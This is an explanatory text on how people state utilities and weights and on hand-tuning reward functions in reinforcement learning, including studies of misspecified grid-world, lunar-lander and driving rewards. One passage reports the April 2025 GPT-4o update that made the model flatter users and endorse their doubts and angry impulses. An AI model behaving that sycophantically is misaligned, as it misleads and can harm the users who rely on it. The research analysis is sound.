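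The utility function a person reports can depend on the type of question used to elicit it. In *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981) re-examined published utility functions for money, each divided into a part above some target and a part below it. They sorted 28 of these functions by question type. With certainty-equivalent questions, 16 of 17 people sought risk below the target and 13 avoided it above. With probability-equivalent questions the pattern reversed, and 9 of 11 people avoided risk below the target while 8 sought it above.

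Those functions came from different studies with different people, so something other than the question could explain the contrast. The three researchers then ran their own experiments and reported in *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982) that certainty-equivalent questions generally make people look more willing to take risks. The curve also depended on the probabilities and amounts in the gambles, whether gains and losses appeared together, whether the person was taking on a risk or passing it to someone else, and the wording. There is no fixed correction for these effects. In *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989), the bias changed direction with the probability in the gamble, and showing people a starting number could also change its size and direction.

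One likely cause is that people don't treat probabilities at face value. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, devised a method that gets round this. In their experiment, people imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. Under disease 1, the common operation gave them R years to live and the new one gave fewer, r. Under disease 2, the common operation gave them 6 years, and they had to say how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to be equally good. Call their answer x₁. If p is the probability of disease 2, and we write x₀ for the 6 years, their indifference means that

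p · [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − p) · [u(R) − u(r)].

In the next question, x₁ replaced the 6 years and everything else stayed the same. The new answer, x₂, gives

p · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − p) · [u(R) − u(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from x₀ to x₁ adds as much utility as the step from x₁ to x₂. Because p cancels, the result holds even if a person exaggerates p or has no idea what it is, as long as she treats it the same way in both questions. Four such questions give four equal steps in utility.

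Wakker and Deneffe then asked the same people the other two types of question. Of 54 participants, 41 gave usable answers, and 20 of those also answered the probability-equivalent questions. The table gives the averages. The utility scale runs from 0 for 6 years to 1 for the last answer in the chain, which averaged 31.5 years.

| Utility | Years by the new method | Years by certainty equivalents | Probability people gave for the years in the second column |
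|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 |

If people maximised expected utility, the second and third columns would match, and so would the first and last. The certainty equivalents are fairly close. The standard gamble is far off, because people wanted better than even odds before they would risk a life span that their earlier answers had placed a quarter of the way up the scale. In a second experiment, with money, the standard gamble gave 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, and the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the new method's results.

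The experiments show that the methods disagree, but not which curve is right. Everyone answered the new method's questions first, so the order could account for some of the difference. The argument for the new method is algebraic. The method usually takes a few more questions, and because each answer goes into the next question, an early mistake carries through to the later answers.

An analyst can test whether the additive form fits by assessing every weight with a standard gamble and checking that the weights add up to 1. But if people habitually ask for odds that are too good, the weights will add up to more than 1 even when the additive form fits their preferences perfectly.

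### Whether there is a preference to measure

In all these experiments, people gave different answers to questions that should have had the same answer. They may know what they want and report it badly, or they may have no definite preference to report. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued around 1980 that the second is often true. Tversky agrees that people do not always have well-defined values, and holds that they often construct a preference while answering, out of whatever the question brings to their attention. If this is true of the traveller, her colleague cannot get closer to her real weight for delay by trying harder, because she had no such weight until somebody asked.

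Some researchers think this goes too far. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues (1995) argue that the utilities of individual levels stay the same from one task to another, while people change their strategy or the weights they give to the attributes. If so, an analyst with a suitable model can recover stable utilities from answers that appear to conflict. This is more reassuring about the single-attribute functions than about the weights, which may still change with the task.

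There is also evidence that people can answer consistently over time. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987), people judged air pollution policies by their cost to consumers and the illness and deaths that would result, and their direct assessments of the outcomes were quite stable over two weeks. But both sides would expect this, since even someone who constructs her preference from the question will probably construct the same one when asked the same question again. The two sides disagree about what happens when the question changes.

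The decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa accept that people's answers sometimes conflict, and say the analyst should point out the conflict and go over the questions again. This wouldn't help someone who held firm but inconsistent views, but Keeney and Raiffa have found that most people are surer of some answers than others, and can reach a consistent set by revising the ones they were unsure about.

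Baron and his colleagues tested this with judgments about health. Suppose someone says that losing the sight of one eye is a quarter as bad as going blind, and that going blind is half as bad as dying. Losing the sight of one eye should then be an eighth as bad as dying, but people who judge that comparison separately usually give a much larger fraction. When the researchers had people resolve such conflicts, nobody seriously objected, and different ways of measuring the same utilities gave more similar results afterwards. This suggests that questioning can lead people to consistent numbers that they are willing to accept, which is nearly all a decision requires. It doesn't prove that those numbers were in their heads all along.

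### Swing weighting and trade-off questions

The weights people give therefore depend heavily on how the analyst asks for them. Ralph Keeney calls the neglect of ranges "the most common critical mistake". Weber and Borcherding (1993) reviewed the evidence in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* and concluded that analysts should avoid methods that rely on judgments of importance. In the two main alternatives, the respondent compares specific changes.

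In swing weighting, the graduate gives points to each swing. The salary swing from $40,000 to $60,000 matters more to her, so she gives it 100. The holiday swing from 10 to 20 days matters a quarter as much, so she gives it 25. Dividing each score by the total of 125 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

She has to look at both ranges to answer, which removes much of the range bias. In Fischer's experiments, the index rose from 0.12 with direct ratings to 0.62 with swing weighting. The remaining bias can still matter. Monat calculated the weights that a buyer with an index of 0.62 would give for his three cars, and the cheapest car would still score higher than the most expensive, by 5.07 to 4.94. He built the example to make the error as damaging as possible, with a very high weight on an attribute that hardly varies. Swing weighting alone also doesn't prevent the splitting effect, because the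 respondent still gives points to every attribute on the list, and two halves of an attribute can easily get more points than the whole.

A trade-off question uses two complete options. The analyst offers the graduate one job with the best salary and the least holiday, $60,000 and 10 days, and another with the worst salary and the most holiday, $40,000 and 20 days. She prefers the first. The analyst lowers its salary until she can't decide between them, which happens at $45,000. A rise from $40,000 to $45,000 is therefore worth as much to her as the whole swing in holiday:

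w(holiday) = w(salary) × u(45,000).

If every dollar is worth the same to her, $45,000 has a utility of 0.25, and the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. But if the first few thousand dollars matter most and $45,000 has a utility of 0.4, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29. The analyst therefore needs the single-attribute utility function for salary to turn her answer into weights, and any error in that function carries over to them. With more attributes, the analyst repeats the question to compare each of the others with salary.

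In this method the graduate only says when two jobs are equally good, without giving points to anything or judging how important it is. Fischer's index for this method was between 0.63 and 0.78, the highest of the three but still below 1. His respondents also put more weight on the most important attribute when they answered trade-off questions than with either of the other methods. This is compatible with the prominence effect, in which people give that attribute less weight in trade-off questions than in choices, because Fischer compared trade-off questions with points and ratings instead. Given both results, nobody can say in general whether trade-off questions give the top attribute too much weight or too little.

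Baron describes a variation that reduces the range bias further. The respondent sees no amounts and has to come up with both changes herself, such as a tax increase and a loss of parkland that would be equally bad.

People still have to answer a trade-off question in some unit, and Baron's shoppers show how much the unit can affect the answer. An analyst can deal with this by asking the question in both directions. Suppose the graduate says she would give up $5,000 of salary for ten more days of holiday, but would give up only five days for another $5,000. A day is worth $500 by the first answer and $1,000 by the second, which would give salary a weight of 0.8 or 0.67, respectively. The analyst can then show her both figures and ask which she would stand by.

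## What happens when specialists tune the weights by trial and error?

In two controlled studies, many specialists who tuned weights by trial and error rewarded the wrong behaviour, even on toy problems. Both studies come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each action it tries and learns which behaviour earns more.

The designer usually writes the reward for a single step as a weighted sum:

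r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures one feature of the step, such as the agent's speed or whether it has crashed. The learning algorithm seeks the behaviour with the highest expected total over a whole run. That total is an additive utility function with the same weights, and its attributes are the features summed over the run. An engineer who adjusts the weights by trial and error is therefore hand-tuning a utility function. This is harder for her than for the traveller's colleague, who sees a new ranking as soon as he changes a weight. She sees only what the agent has learned to do, and it can behave badly either because the weights are wrong or because it hasn't learned properly.

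### The tuning loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop of proposing a reward function, training an agent on it, evaluating the agent's behaviour, and revising the function. Researchers jokingly call this "graduate student descent". Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function, which fits the survey of published driving rewards.

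*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) describes one expert tuning weights by trial and error. The task was to make a simulated car lap a track as fast as possible without leaving the road. The expert set four weights, for speed, leaving the road, position across the road, and following a set line. After each round of training, the expert saw a summary of 250 test runs, but no video, and then chose new weights.

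| Round | Completed the lap | Left the road | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 86.8% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| 6 | 26.0% | 22.0% | 52.0% |

With the first weights, the car hardly ever finished in time, and with the second, it usually drove off the road. The expert found a good balance after three more rounds, but the next change lost most of the gain. The expert could go back to the fifth set of weights, so the session was still a success, but could not have told from four improvements in a row that the next change would do so much damage. A language model that did the same job from the same summaries made smaller changes between rounds and reached 80.4 per cent in its last round. The expert's session was one person on one track, so it illustrates the tuning loop but doesn't show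 how often such collapses happen. Afonso and colleagues also point out that changes to a game's levels or physics can make good weights obsolete, and the tuning then has to start again.

The loop also depends on someone noticing when the behaviour is bad. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, language models wrote and revised reward functions for simulated robots in the same kind of loop, and two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and rated whether each had done its task. On simple jobs for a robot arm, the ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's own scores. On tasks that involved helping a patient, the correlation was only 0.36. One robot that scored well at scratching an itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on a video, so an engineer who only watched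 might have kept those weights.

### Four numbers in a grid world

Booth and colleagues ran the first controlled study of trial-and-error reward design, in which they gave 30 people a very small problem. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the paths. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It is hungry on every step unless it ate on the step before, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The goal is for the agent to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

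The participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour and could train as many agents as they had time for. The table shows the simplest correct answer and the numbers that two participants chose.

| State | Simplest correct answer | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
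| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The correct reward function only restates the goal, and every algorithm available to participants could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added rewards or penalties for other things, usually to guide the agent towards the water. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each. Some gave reasons for every number, while others guessed. One said of the third number, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

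Booth and colleagues then checked whether each final function expressed the goal. They used value iteration, which calculates nearly the best possible behaviour for a given reward function, so an agent's failure to learn could not affect the result. The instructions had asked for a function that worked in every layout. When the food and water were in adjacent corners and easy to reach, the best behaviour under 25 of the 30 functions was also the best for the real goal. When they were as far apart as possible, this was true of only 14.

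The first twelve participants had a 6 × 6 grid, and four of them passed the harder test. The researchers saw people struggling and cut the grid to 4 × 4 for the other eighteen, ten of whom passed. Even on the smaller grid, 44 per cent of the functions were wrong for at least one layout.

All but one of the participants were students, including 17 doctoral students and seven undergraduates, and some counted as experts because they had taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. Professionals with more than an hour might do better, though they rarely get a problem with four numbers and an exact definition of success. The study shows that people with training in the field can misstate a simple goal and not notice, but it doesn't show that about half of all industrial reward functions are faulty.

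### Rewarding moments instead of whole runs

Participants made most of the mistakes because they asked how good each state was and gave better states higher numbers. Booth and colleagues recorded this kind of reasoning in 83 per cent of participants. Participant 25 explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got 1, and that being both was worst, so it got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty seemed fairly good, so it got 0.3.

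The agent doesn't compare single states, however. It adds up the rewards, and under these numbers the best it can do is stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid. On a good trip, the agent walks nine steps without getting thirsty, eats for ten, becomes thirsty, and walks nine steps back. It earns

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 = 3.7

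over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Most trips go worse than that, since there is a 61 per cent chance that it gets thirsty before it reaches the food. If it stays at the water it earns 0.3 on every step when it isn't thirsty. Even if it were thirsty one step in ten, it would average 0.17.

With the simplest correct reward values, the agent earns nothing for standing at the water, so drinking is useful only because it makes eating possible. Participant 25 rewarded drinking itself, so the agent could collect that reward indefinitely without eating.

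Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this didn't always prevent the mistake. Participant 23 warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food, yet submitted a function that gave that state a reward of 0.5. The function worked when the food was close, but when the food was far away, the agent earned more reward by staying at the water.

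### Weights that suit only one algorithm

A reward function can express the goal perfectly and still be hard to learn from. Someone who tunes by watching trained agents tends to keep whatever works with the algorithm they are using. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the data it was trained on well but fits new data badly.

To measure it, they gave each of the four numbers one of nine values, from −1 to 1. They removed the functions that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each function and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent not hungry over all of training. Then they changed one setting, repeated everything, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

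| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings put 56 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The last row uses functions that participants wrote during the study and that were correct in easy layouts. One of these functions kept the agent fed for a total of 232,055 steps with one algorithm and 107 with another.

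The results for the discount factor are a little misleading, because it affects preferences as well as learning. It sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A meal nine steps away keeps 91 per cent of its value when the factor is 0.99, but only 13 per cent when it is 0.8 and 0.2 per cent when it is 0.5. Changing the factor therefore changes the utility function itself, so different weights may really be best. The learning rate gives a cleaner test because it only controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, and the correlation there was just as weak. Some of the disagreement must also be noise, since each score averages only ten runs, but noise can't explain all of it. When the researchers retested the best function for one setting against the top three from another, with a thousand runs each, the difference was statistically significant in 16 of 18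 comparisons.

They found the same problem among their participants. Of the 30, 22 had tried several functions and submitted one that was correct in the easy layout. The researchers retrained agents on every function these 22 had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a function the participant had abandoned outperformed the final one with at least one of the algorithms, by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 runs, or an average of at least four steps per run.

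Participant 20 at one stage had the numbers −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, in the order of the table of states, and later submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100. With one algorithm, the first set scored 138,092 and the second 1,031. Yet the two sets express nearly the same preferences. If we rescale both so that the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, the first becomes 0, 0.18, 0 and 1, and the second 0, 0.19, 0.10 and 1. Every run lasts 200 steps, so rescaling doesn't change which runs are better. The score probably fell because the algorithm didn't work well with numbers a hundred times larger.

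The figure of 15 in 22 probably makes the participants look worse than they were. The researchers had said they would train each participant's final agent with the algorithm and settings that participant chose, and they offered a $10 bonus for the ten best results. Dropping a function that did badly with your own algorithm was sensible under those rules. The researchers also left those choices out of the test for overfitting, and counted a participant as overfitting if any of three other algorithms did better with an earlier function than with the final one. Overfitting causes harm later, when someone reuses the function with another algorithm or uses it to compare two algorithms, which unfairly favours the one it was tuned for.

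### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether better feedback would help. They recruited 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. The weights covered changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, the use of two types of engine, crashing, and landing safely.

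The participants tuned the weights without training any agents. They watched 15 pairs of short videos, and an expert, one of the researchers, had marked the better flight in each pair. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new total reward for each flight, so they could check whether the expert's preferred flight now scored higher. Six of them also saw a single number that measured how well the rewards matched the expert's preferences across all the pairs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced this measure, which is a version of Kendall's tau. It is 1 if the preferred flight scores higher in every pair and −1 if it scores lower in every pair.

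After each session, the researchers trained five agents on the final weights and tested them on 125 landings. The table shows every participant's result.

| Saw the agreement score? | Adjustments | Final agreement | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 0.68 | 0% |
| No | 21 | 0.61 | 0% |
| No | 79 | 0.24 | 0% |
| No | 54 | 0.41 | 0% |
| No | 86 | 0.64 | 99.2% |
| Yes | 19 | 0.75 | 60% |
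| Yes | 5 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Yes | 16 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Yes | 55 | 0.73 | 16.8% |
| Yes | 80 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Yes | 89 | 0.81 | 99.2% |

The average success rate was 0.20 without the score and 0.63 with it. The groups made 50 and 44 adjustments on average, which the paper's introduction rounds to 40, but individuals made anywhere from 5 to 89. Making more adjustments didn't guarantee success, as one person landed every time after five adjustments while another made 79 and never landed. Good weights did exist, since the environment's default weights on the same eight features also land every time.

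The score probably helps, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The control group had only five people, so one more success would have doubled its average to 0.40. The score also lowered the participants' own ratings of their workload by about 30 per cent (p = 0.02).

Some of the weights were simple mistakes. The person who made 79 adjustments gave crashing a reward of 20. Two others, one from each group, gave the distance weight the wrong sign, so the lander earned points for moving away from the pad. None of these three functions produced a landing on the pad.

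Other failures are harder to diagnose. One participant set seven weights to zero and gave 1,000 for a safe landing. These weights agreed fairly well with the expert, at 0.73, but only 16.8 per cent of landings were on the pad. The agents may have struggled to learn from a reward that comes only at the end. Or they may have learned to land safely off the pad, since a safe landing anywhere earns the 1,000. We can't tell which from the success rate, because Muslimani and colleagues had no equivalent of the value iteration that Booth and colleagues used to distinguish a misstated goal from a failure to learn.

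Making dozens of adjustments to tune eight weights is a lot of work, even with the score. This is one reason researchers such as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, 2026) learn the weights from preferences instead.

### Weighted rewards for language models

Developers also train language models on weighted sums of rewards, such as one for correctness and one for brevity. Experiments in which researchers deliberately varied these weights show how well someone could steer a model by changing a weight and watching the result. Because the researchers varied the weights deliberately, the experiments provide little evidence about human judgement.

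In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus w for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), right or wrong. On a set of competition problems, lowering w from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model didn't start to write noticeably longer answers until w was lowered to 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, so the model maximises the reward for brevity first, whatever its weight.

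What the weights mean may also explain part of this. A model gains from giving up the brevity reward only if a longer answer raises its chance of being correct by more than w. When w is 0.5, that is more than 50 percentage points, and there may be few problems where extra length helps that much. If so, cutting w from 1 to 0.5 would change very little, even for a model that learned perfectly. These thresholds are only approximate because the training algorithms rescale the rewards.

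The researchers then gave the brevity reward only for correct answers. A long answer was then better if it multiplied the chance of being correct by more than 1 + w, a much lower threshold than before on hard problems. With this change, lowering the weight steadily increased the share of long answers. Someone tuning the original function could have tried several weights, seen no effect, and wrongly concluded that brevity hardly mattered.

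Raising the weight on a score can lower that score. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models to turn written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. The reward combined scores for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. With equal weights, one of the models, Llama, scored 0.926 for syntax. When the researchers gave syntax three times the weight of each of the others, Llama's syntax score fell to 0.662.

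This can't be because the new weights asked for worse syntax. We can score both versions of the model with the new weights:

- trained with equal weights: (3 × 0.926 + 0.934 + 0.594) / 5 = 0.86
- trained with triple weight on syntax: (3 × 0.662 + 0.884 + 0.551) / 5 = 0.68

The version trained with equal weights is better even by the standard that the other version was trained to meet. The other version's training must have got stuck on a worse solution than it could have found. An engineer who saw only the drop in syntax might mistakenly raise the syntax weight again or decide that the syntax score was faulty.

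Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the safest default, but their results are mixed. For the other model, Qwen, tripling the weight on readability raised its readability score from 0.923 to 0.946. Chance variation between training runs also seems to be large. The researchers programmed the equal-weight reward in two mathematically identical ways. When they trained Llama without first showing it example diagrams, one version scored 0.839 for syntax and the other 0.664. Because identical rewards can produce such different scores, a single run per setting is weak evidence about the effect of any weight.

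OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Adding a new term to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the existing terms, even if their weights stay the same.

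Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Three days later, OpenAI started to withdraw it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and didn't publish the weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward.

### Tuning without a learning algorithm

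The traveller's colleague doesn't have to worry about learning rates, overfitting to an algorithm, or the odd results with Llama, which are problems for people who train agents. A program that ranks 225 flights calculates every score exactly, so it doesn't have to learn from the function.

The errors that Booth and colleagues found by value iteration do carry over, because they remain even when a computer finds nearly the best behaviour for the numbers it is given. They are most likely when a utility function adds up scores over time. Suppose the colleague scores each hour of the journey separately, giving 1 point for an hour in business class and 0.2 for an hour in economy. Both numbers look reasonable, since business class is more comfortable. But a sixteen-hour flight in business class then scores 16 and an eight-hour one scores 8, so the program will book her the longest flight it can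 find. He can catch this by comparing the totals for whole journeys instead of checking only the hourly scores.

The lunar-lander study offers more direct evidence, because its participants tuned as he does, by changing a weight and looking at the new scores. Their final agreement with the expert doesn't depend on how well any agent learned. It averaged 0.52 for people who didn't see the score and 0.68 for people who did. If there were no ties, the two groups ranked only about 76 and 84 per cent of pairs correctly, even after dozens of adjustments with the expert's preferences in front of them.

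The colleague could copy the method with very little effort. He would ask the traveller to choose one flight from each of fifteen pairs. Each time he changed a weight, he would count how many of her choices his table reproduced. Before that, he had checked the table against only one pair, and he had guessed which flight she would choose.

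## What does a hand-tuned function imply in cases nobody tested?

Suppose the traveller's colleague adjusts his weights until the table reproduces all fifteen of her choices. He may still have the wrong weights, because many sets of weights can reproduce those choices but give different rankings of flights she hasn't compared.

### What a comparison rules out

An engineer is choosing weights for a program that picks taxi routes. The program scores each route from 0 to 1 on speed, comfort and safety, in that order. She is considering two sets of weights, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and tests them on two equally safe routes, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The first set gives the routes 0.65 and 0.35, and the second gives them 0.60 and 0.40. Both sets choose the faster route, as she wanted.

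More tests of this kind won't help her. When two routes are equally safe, safety adds the same amount to both scores, so only speed and comfort can separate them. Both sets give speed twice the weight of comfort, so they agree on every such pair. They disagree once safety varies too:

| Route | Score with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Score with (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
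| (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.32 | 0.48 |

With the first set, the taxi takes the route with the worst possible safety score. The engineer's tests would have come out the same with any safety weight from 0 to 0.99, as long as speed counted twice as much as comfort. But for the pair in the table, the order changes when the safety weight passes about 0.23.

In general, if a person prefers option x to option y, the right weights must satisfy

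Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) > 0.

Each inequality of this kind divides the possible weights with a flat boundary and rules out everything on one side. Shi and Knox (2026) explain in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that after several answers, a region remains in which every set of weights fits all the answers. The agreement score that Muslimani and colleagues gave to some of their participants can't distinguish between weights in this region, because they all score a perfect 1.

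Tests with obvious answers are the easiest to write, but they often rule out very few combinations of weights. If one route is better on all three attributes, every set of positive weights ranks it first, so the test rules out nothing. Preferring (0.9, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) excludes only weights above 8/9 on safety, which is about 1 per cent of the possible combinations. The first test, between a fast route and a comfortable one, excluded half of them.

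### Choosing the test cases

Test cases therefore need to vary every attribute against every other. Suppose each of the traveller's fifteen pairs differs only in class and connections, or only in duration and delay. Her colleague could double the weights of class and connections, rescale all four weights to sum to 1, and still reproduce every choice.

In theory, a chain of trade-offs linking all the attributes is enough to determine every other trade-off. But a choice between two flights gives only a range for a trade-off, and the ranges widen along the chain. If a traveler's choices show that duration counts between 1 and 1.5 times as much as connections, and connections between 1 and 1.5 times as much as class, then duration could count anywhere from 1 to 2.25 times as much as class. Testing duration directly against class would narrow that range. The levels of each attribute also need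 to vary, since choices between flights that are at most an hour late don't show how much she would mind a four-hour delay.

A few well-chosen cases can be enough to check whether a robot's reward function leads to the behaviour a person wants. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes short tests of this kind. In one example, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal worth 50 points, and loses 1 point for each square of land and 50 for each square of water. The test checks only that the robot ranks reaching the goal above crossing more land, and land above water. If it passes both comparisons, its best route is also the best one for the person. The proof assumes that the robot behaves optimally for some weighted sum of the same features, and it covers only that map.

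The same researchers also used a driving simulator. When a computer played the part of the person, one test of six questions, selected from 100 stated preferences, classified every reward function correctly. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

It can be hard to guess which cases will be useful to test. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that helps designers set six weights for a simulated car. The program keeps sets of weights that fit the designer's work so far and proposes the traffic situation that would best tell them apart. The paper compares this method with picking situations at random and picking those that looked hardest, where other cars and traffic cones were closest. With simulated designers, the method led to better driving in new situations than either alternative. In a study of 14 robotics experts from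 the researchers' own university, the weights the experts designed with this method broke the fewest rules in new situations. The seven rules covered things like collisions and leaving the road.

One situation the program proposed looked easy, a nearly empty road with two other cars, but the car crashed. The situations that looked hardest tended to resemble each other, and the designers had probably already dealt with them. In other proposed situations, the car narrowly missed something without breaking any of the seven rules, so an engineer who only counted violations would have overlooked the problem. The method can only find failures among the situations it can choose from, so it could still miss one that first occurs on a real road. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) addresses that problem by having the agent treat the designed function as evidence about the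 intended one.

Shi and Knox would instead construct each comparison from scratch, so that the answer rules out roughly half of the remaining region of possible weights. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than the number of weights. However, either answer is consistent with some of the remaining weights, so a mistaken answer never produces a contradiction. Their paper is purely theoretical. People make enough mistakes on preference questions that an analyst would still want to ask some redundant ones as a check.

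### Comparing outcomes whose order is obvious

A designer can also check a finished function directly, most simply by taking two outcomes whose order is beyond dispute and seeing whether the function ranks them correctly. One outcome should be better on some attribute and much worse on another, because any function with positive weights will rank them correctly if one is better in every way.

Suppose the traveller is flying to an important meeting. She would obviously rather arrive on time in economy than four hours late in business class, on otherwise identical flights. Her colleague's original weights rank the flights this way, because delay has a weight of 0.25 and class 0.20. But when he raised the weight of class to 0.25 to rank ticket B above ticket A, he also gave these two flights the same score, and he never checked this comparison.

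A function can rank every certain outcome correctly and still handle risk badly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives the example of a function for a car that assigns 10 to arriving safely, 0 to staying parked and −50 to crashing. These outcomes are in the right order, but a drive with a 90 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of crashing has an expected score of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, even though hardly anyone would accept that risk of a crash.

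### Finding the risk at which the function is indifferent

A second check finds the exact risk at which acting and not acting have the same expected score. Let A be a crash, B staying parked and C a safe arrival, and let G be the total score of each. This is a standard gamble in reverse: the utilities are already known, so we can solve for the probability of arriving, p:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

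G(B) − G(A) = p[G(C) − G(A)]

p = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(A)]

If a crash scores −40, staying parked 0 and arriving 10, driving has a higher expected score than staying parked whenever the chance of arriving is above 40/50, or 80 per cent. The function therefore allows up to one crash for every four arrivals.

Most people find it easier to judge a distance than a probability. If the route is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 4 × 10 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the one that fails, which is one crash every 45 km. For a route of length L, the distance per crash is

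(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × L.

The designer can also work backwards from an acceptable crash rate to the penalty it requires. Rearranging the first equation gives

p / (1 − p) = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(B)].

Suppose she would tolerate one crash every 100,000 km. On the 10 km route, the left-hand side has to be 9,999.5, so the crash score has to change from −40 to −99,995, a number few people would choose by instinct.

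On a 1 km route, the original three scores would allow a crash every 4.5 km. A function that gives the same reward for every arrival, whatever the distance, allows more crashes per kilometre on short trips than on long ones.

The same approach works for less dramatic risks. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a function that rewards a car for the proportion of the route it completes. In its example, one taxi service always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and another cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both complete half the route on average, so they have the same expected score, but the researchers would much rather use the service that cancels.

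### Published reward functions for driving

The same paper, from 2021, applied both checks to reward functions that other researchers had published between 2017 and 2020. Of the nine with enough detail to estimate the scores, seven gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. The table shows three of those seven, followed by the two functions that got the order right.

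| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Left turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the last row, the paper prints −515.7, but the reward formula gives −2,342, which also matches the probability the paper reports.)

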